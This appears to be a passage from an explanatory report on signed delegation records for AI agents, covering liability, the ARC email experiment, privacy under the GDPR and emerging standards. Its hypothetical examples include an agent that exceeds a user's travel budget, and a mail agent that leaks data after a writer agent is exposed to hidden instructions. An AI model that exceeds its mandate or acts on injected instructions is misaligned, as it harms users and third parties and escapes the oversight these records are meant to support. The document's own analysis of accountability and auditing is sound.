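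*What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes liability as perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents. One of its examples is an agent that books a trip and exceeds the user's budget. If the user and the travel service disagree about the limit, a signed authorization stating the amount settles that point. They can then argue about who pays without first arguing about what the user asked for.

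### Why a chain doesn't decide who pays

Knowing what happened doesn't determine who bears the loss. According to Otsuka and colleagues, no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous AI agents as of April 2026. They add that the EU AI Act classifies AI systems by risk but doesn't assign responsibility when a delegated agent exceeds its mandate. Ordinary contract and negligence law still applies. Signatures can't settle questions a court might ask under that law, such as whether the contractor should have protected the writer against hidden instructions, or whether Alice's company should have let it see customers' names.

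The person who requested a task may also not be responsible for the agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) therefore records ownership separately from permission. In its example, the owner of a trading agent allows it to trade up to $50,000 for a limited period. The permission ends with the period, while the ownership record identifies who is accountable for the agent. Alice doesn't own any of the four agents she uses, and her HDP token has no field for their owners.

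Tomašev and colleagues derive liability from contracts. Suppose Alice's company hires the contractor to run the writer, and the contractor hires a mail company to run the mail agent. If the mail agent caused the leak, Alice's company claims compensation from the contractor. The contractor can't excuse itself by blaming the mail company, but it can then claim compensation from the mail company.

Checking follows the same route. The contractor verifies the mail company's work, signs a report on it and sends the report to Alice's company. Alice's company checks the contractor's own work and whether the contractor properly verified the mail company's work. The signed records are evidence for these claims, and the contracts determine what each company owes.

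This becomes harder as chains grow longer. If ten companies take part, a claim may have to pass through nine contracts, and one bankrupt company can interrupt it. Tomašev and colleagues warn of an accountability vacuum between the original request and the final action, because a user can't reasonably audit a distant subcontractor. They also expect each agent to pass on any instruction that doesn't break its own rules, without considering whether the instruction makes sense. Every operator in a fully signed chain could then argue that its agent only did as instructed.

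Their remedy is a liability firebreak, a point where an agent must either take on full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the person for a new authorization. They list sending an external email among the irreversible actions that need stricter firebreaks. In Alice's task, the mail agent would stop before using an outside address unless its operator accepted liability for the consequences. A signed record would prove who accepted. However, the proposal is untested, and few companies are likely to accept unlimited liability for other companies' agents without charging for it.

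A chain that starts with a named person can also make it too easy to blame that person. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "moral crumple zone" for an arrangement in which people are there to absorb liability but have no meaningful control. Alice approved one sentence and never saw the database query or the list of recipients. Asking her to approve every step wouldn't necessarily help, because people who receive too many requests tend to accept them without reading them.

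### What happened when email tried signed chains

Email has already provided a test of whether a valid chain helps when recipients don't know the signers. The test arose because mailing lists often add a footer to each message, which invalidates the sender's signature. The recipient's server then can't distinguish the message from a forgery.

*The Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) Protocol* (Andersen, Long and colleagues, 2019), an experimental IETF specification, lets each mail server that handles a message extend the chain by recording the authentication results it saw and signing that record. A recipient can then accept a message with a broken signature because a mailing list's server recorded that the signature was valid when the message reached it.

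A spammer can run a server, write a message in a bank's name, add a false record that the bank's signature was valid, and sign it. The chain would pass every cryptographic check, so the recipient still has to decide whether to trust the server.

Adams and Levine (2026) call for ending the roughly ten-year ARC experiment in *Reclassifying ARC as Historic*, a draft from the IETF's email authentication working group. They report that ARC worked inside single organisations, whose operators already trusted their own servers. Between organisations that did not know each other, recipients needed a reputation system for signers, and attempts to build one for the whole internet failed. Even early adopters relied on lists of servers they had decided to trust, which gave attackers a reason to infiltrate or imitate those servers. Unclear guidance on how to use ARC may also have held ARC back.

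Agent chains face the same difficulty. Alice's company can put its contractor's key on a list. If the contractor's agent finds an unknown agent online and hires it, the unknown agent's valid signature doesn't show that its record is true. Liu and Yu's closed registry keeps strangers out, but somebody has to decide whom to admit, and admitted operators can still be dishonest.

Adams and Levine point out that a valid ARC chain can show that a server handled a message but not what it changed. Agent chains that record output hashes or full messages have an advantage over ARC, because an auditor can use those records to locate the change.

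Under the draft, recipients may still verify ARC records to investigate an incident, but they shouldn't deliver a message merely because its chain is valid. HDP is likewise restricted to audits, which avoids giving a stranger access based on the stranger's own signature. The auditor still has to judge whether to believe the records.

### Permanent records and privacy

A record detailed enough to settle a dispute can reveal a lot about the user. Flanagan describes a user who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets them to a job interview they are hiding from their employer. If an HDP token contained that request, every agent and service that received the unencrypted token could read it. A service that recognised the same identifier in several tokens could connect the trip with the user's other activities. Flanagan notes that a service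 can sometimes confirm an agent's authority without learning who granted it.

Opaque identifiers such as `usr-417` already hide Alice's name, and Dalugoda also lets agents remove the whole section of the token that identifies the user before they forward it. But removing that section invalidates the root signature, so recipients can't verify the shortened copy. Dalugoda warns that a token with identifying information may count as personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and advises limiting how long companies keep it.

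The GDPR gives people a right to have their data deleted in some circumstances. If Alice's company deletes her request from a signed token, verification fails just as it would after tampering. One solution is to sign a hash of the request and store the text separately, so the company can delete the text without breaking the signatures. The hash should also cover a secret random number, which the company deletes with the text. Otherwise anyone could hash likely requests until one matched.

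After the deletion, an auditor can still confirm the number and order of the hops but can no longer read what Alice asked for. The company therefore has to weigh her privacy against the chance that someone will complain later.

A complete chain would show Alice's company which mail company the contractor uses, which the contractor may want to keep secret. Tomašev and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which let an agent prove a property of its result without revealing the underlying data. They expect these proofs to add delay and computation.

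### Standards, legal duties and adoption

The IETF has begun to discuss audit records for agents, but the work is at an early stage. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, by Kuehlewind and Birkholz, is an individual Internet-Draft from May 2026. Liu and Yu describe it as a broader framework for recording delegation across different systems, and say their own signed records could contribute evidence to it.

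Flanagan reports that the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco included a session called Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT). It was a "birds of a feather" session, where participants explore whether a topic needs organised work. Such a session doesn't commit the IETF to producing a standard.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act doesn't require companies to sign each log entry or link it to earlier ones, so a conventional log could satisfy the logging duty. An assistant that emails sales reports would probably not count as high-risk.

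Of the 30 deployed agent systems surveyed in the *2025 AI Agent Index*, cited by Dalugoda, only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically. A signed request can identify the agent that contacts a website without including any delegation history, so even fewer systems may have complete chains. Many organisations also lack the groundwork for such chains. In a survey cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% treated agents as having their own identities.

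Newer agent payment protocols use signatures. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which a signed mandate uses a hash to link the user's authorization to the contents of a transaction. The protocol also returns a receipt. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets merchants authenticate agents. Payments are a promising area for signed records because banks and merchants already have rules about who bears the loss from a disputed transaction.
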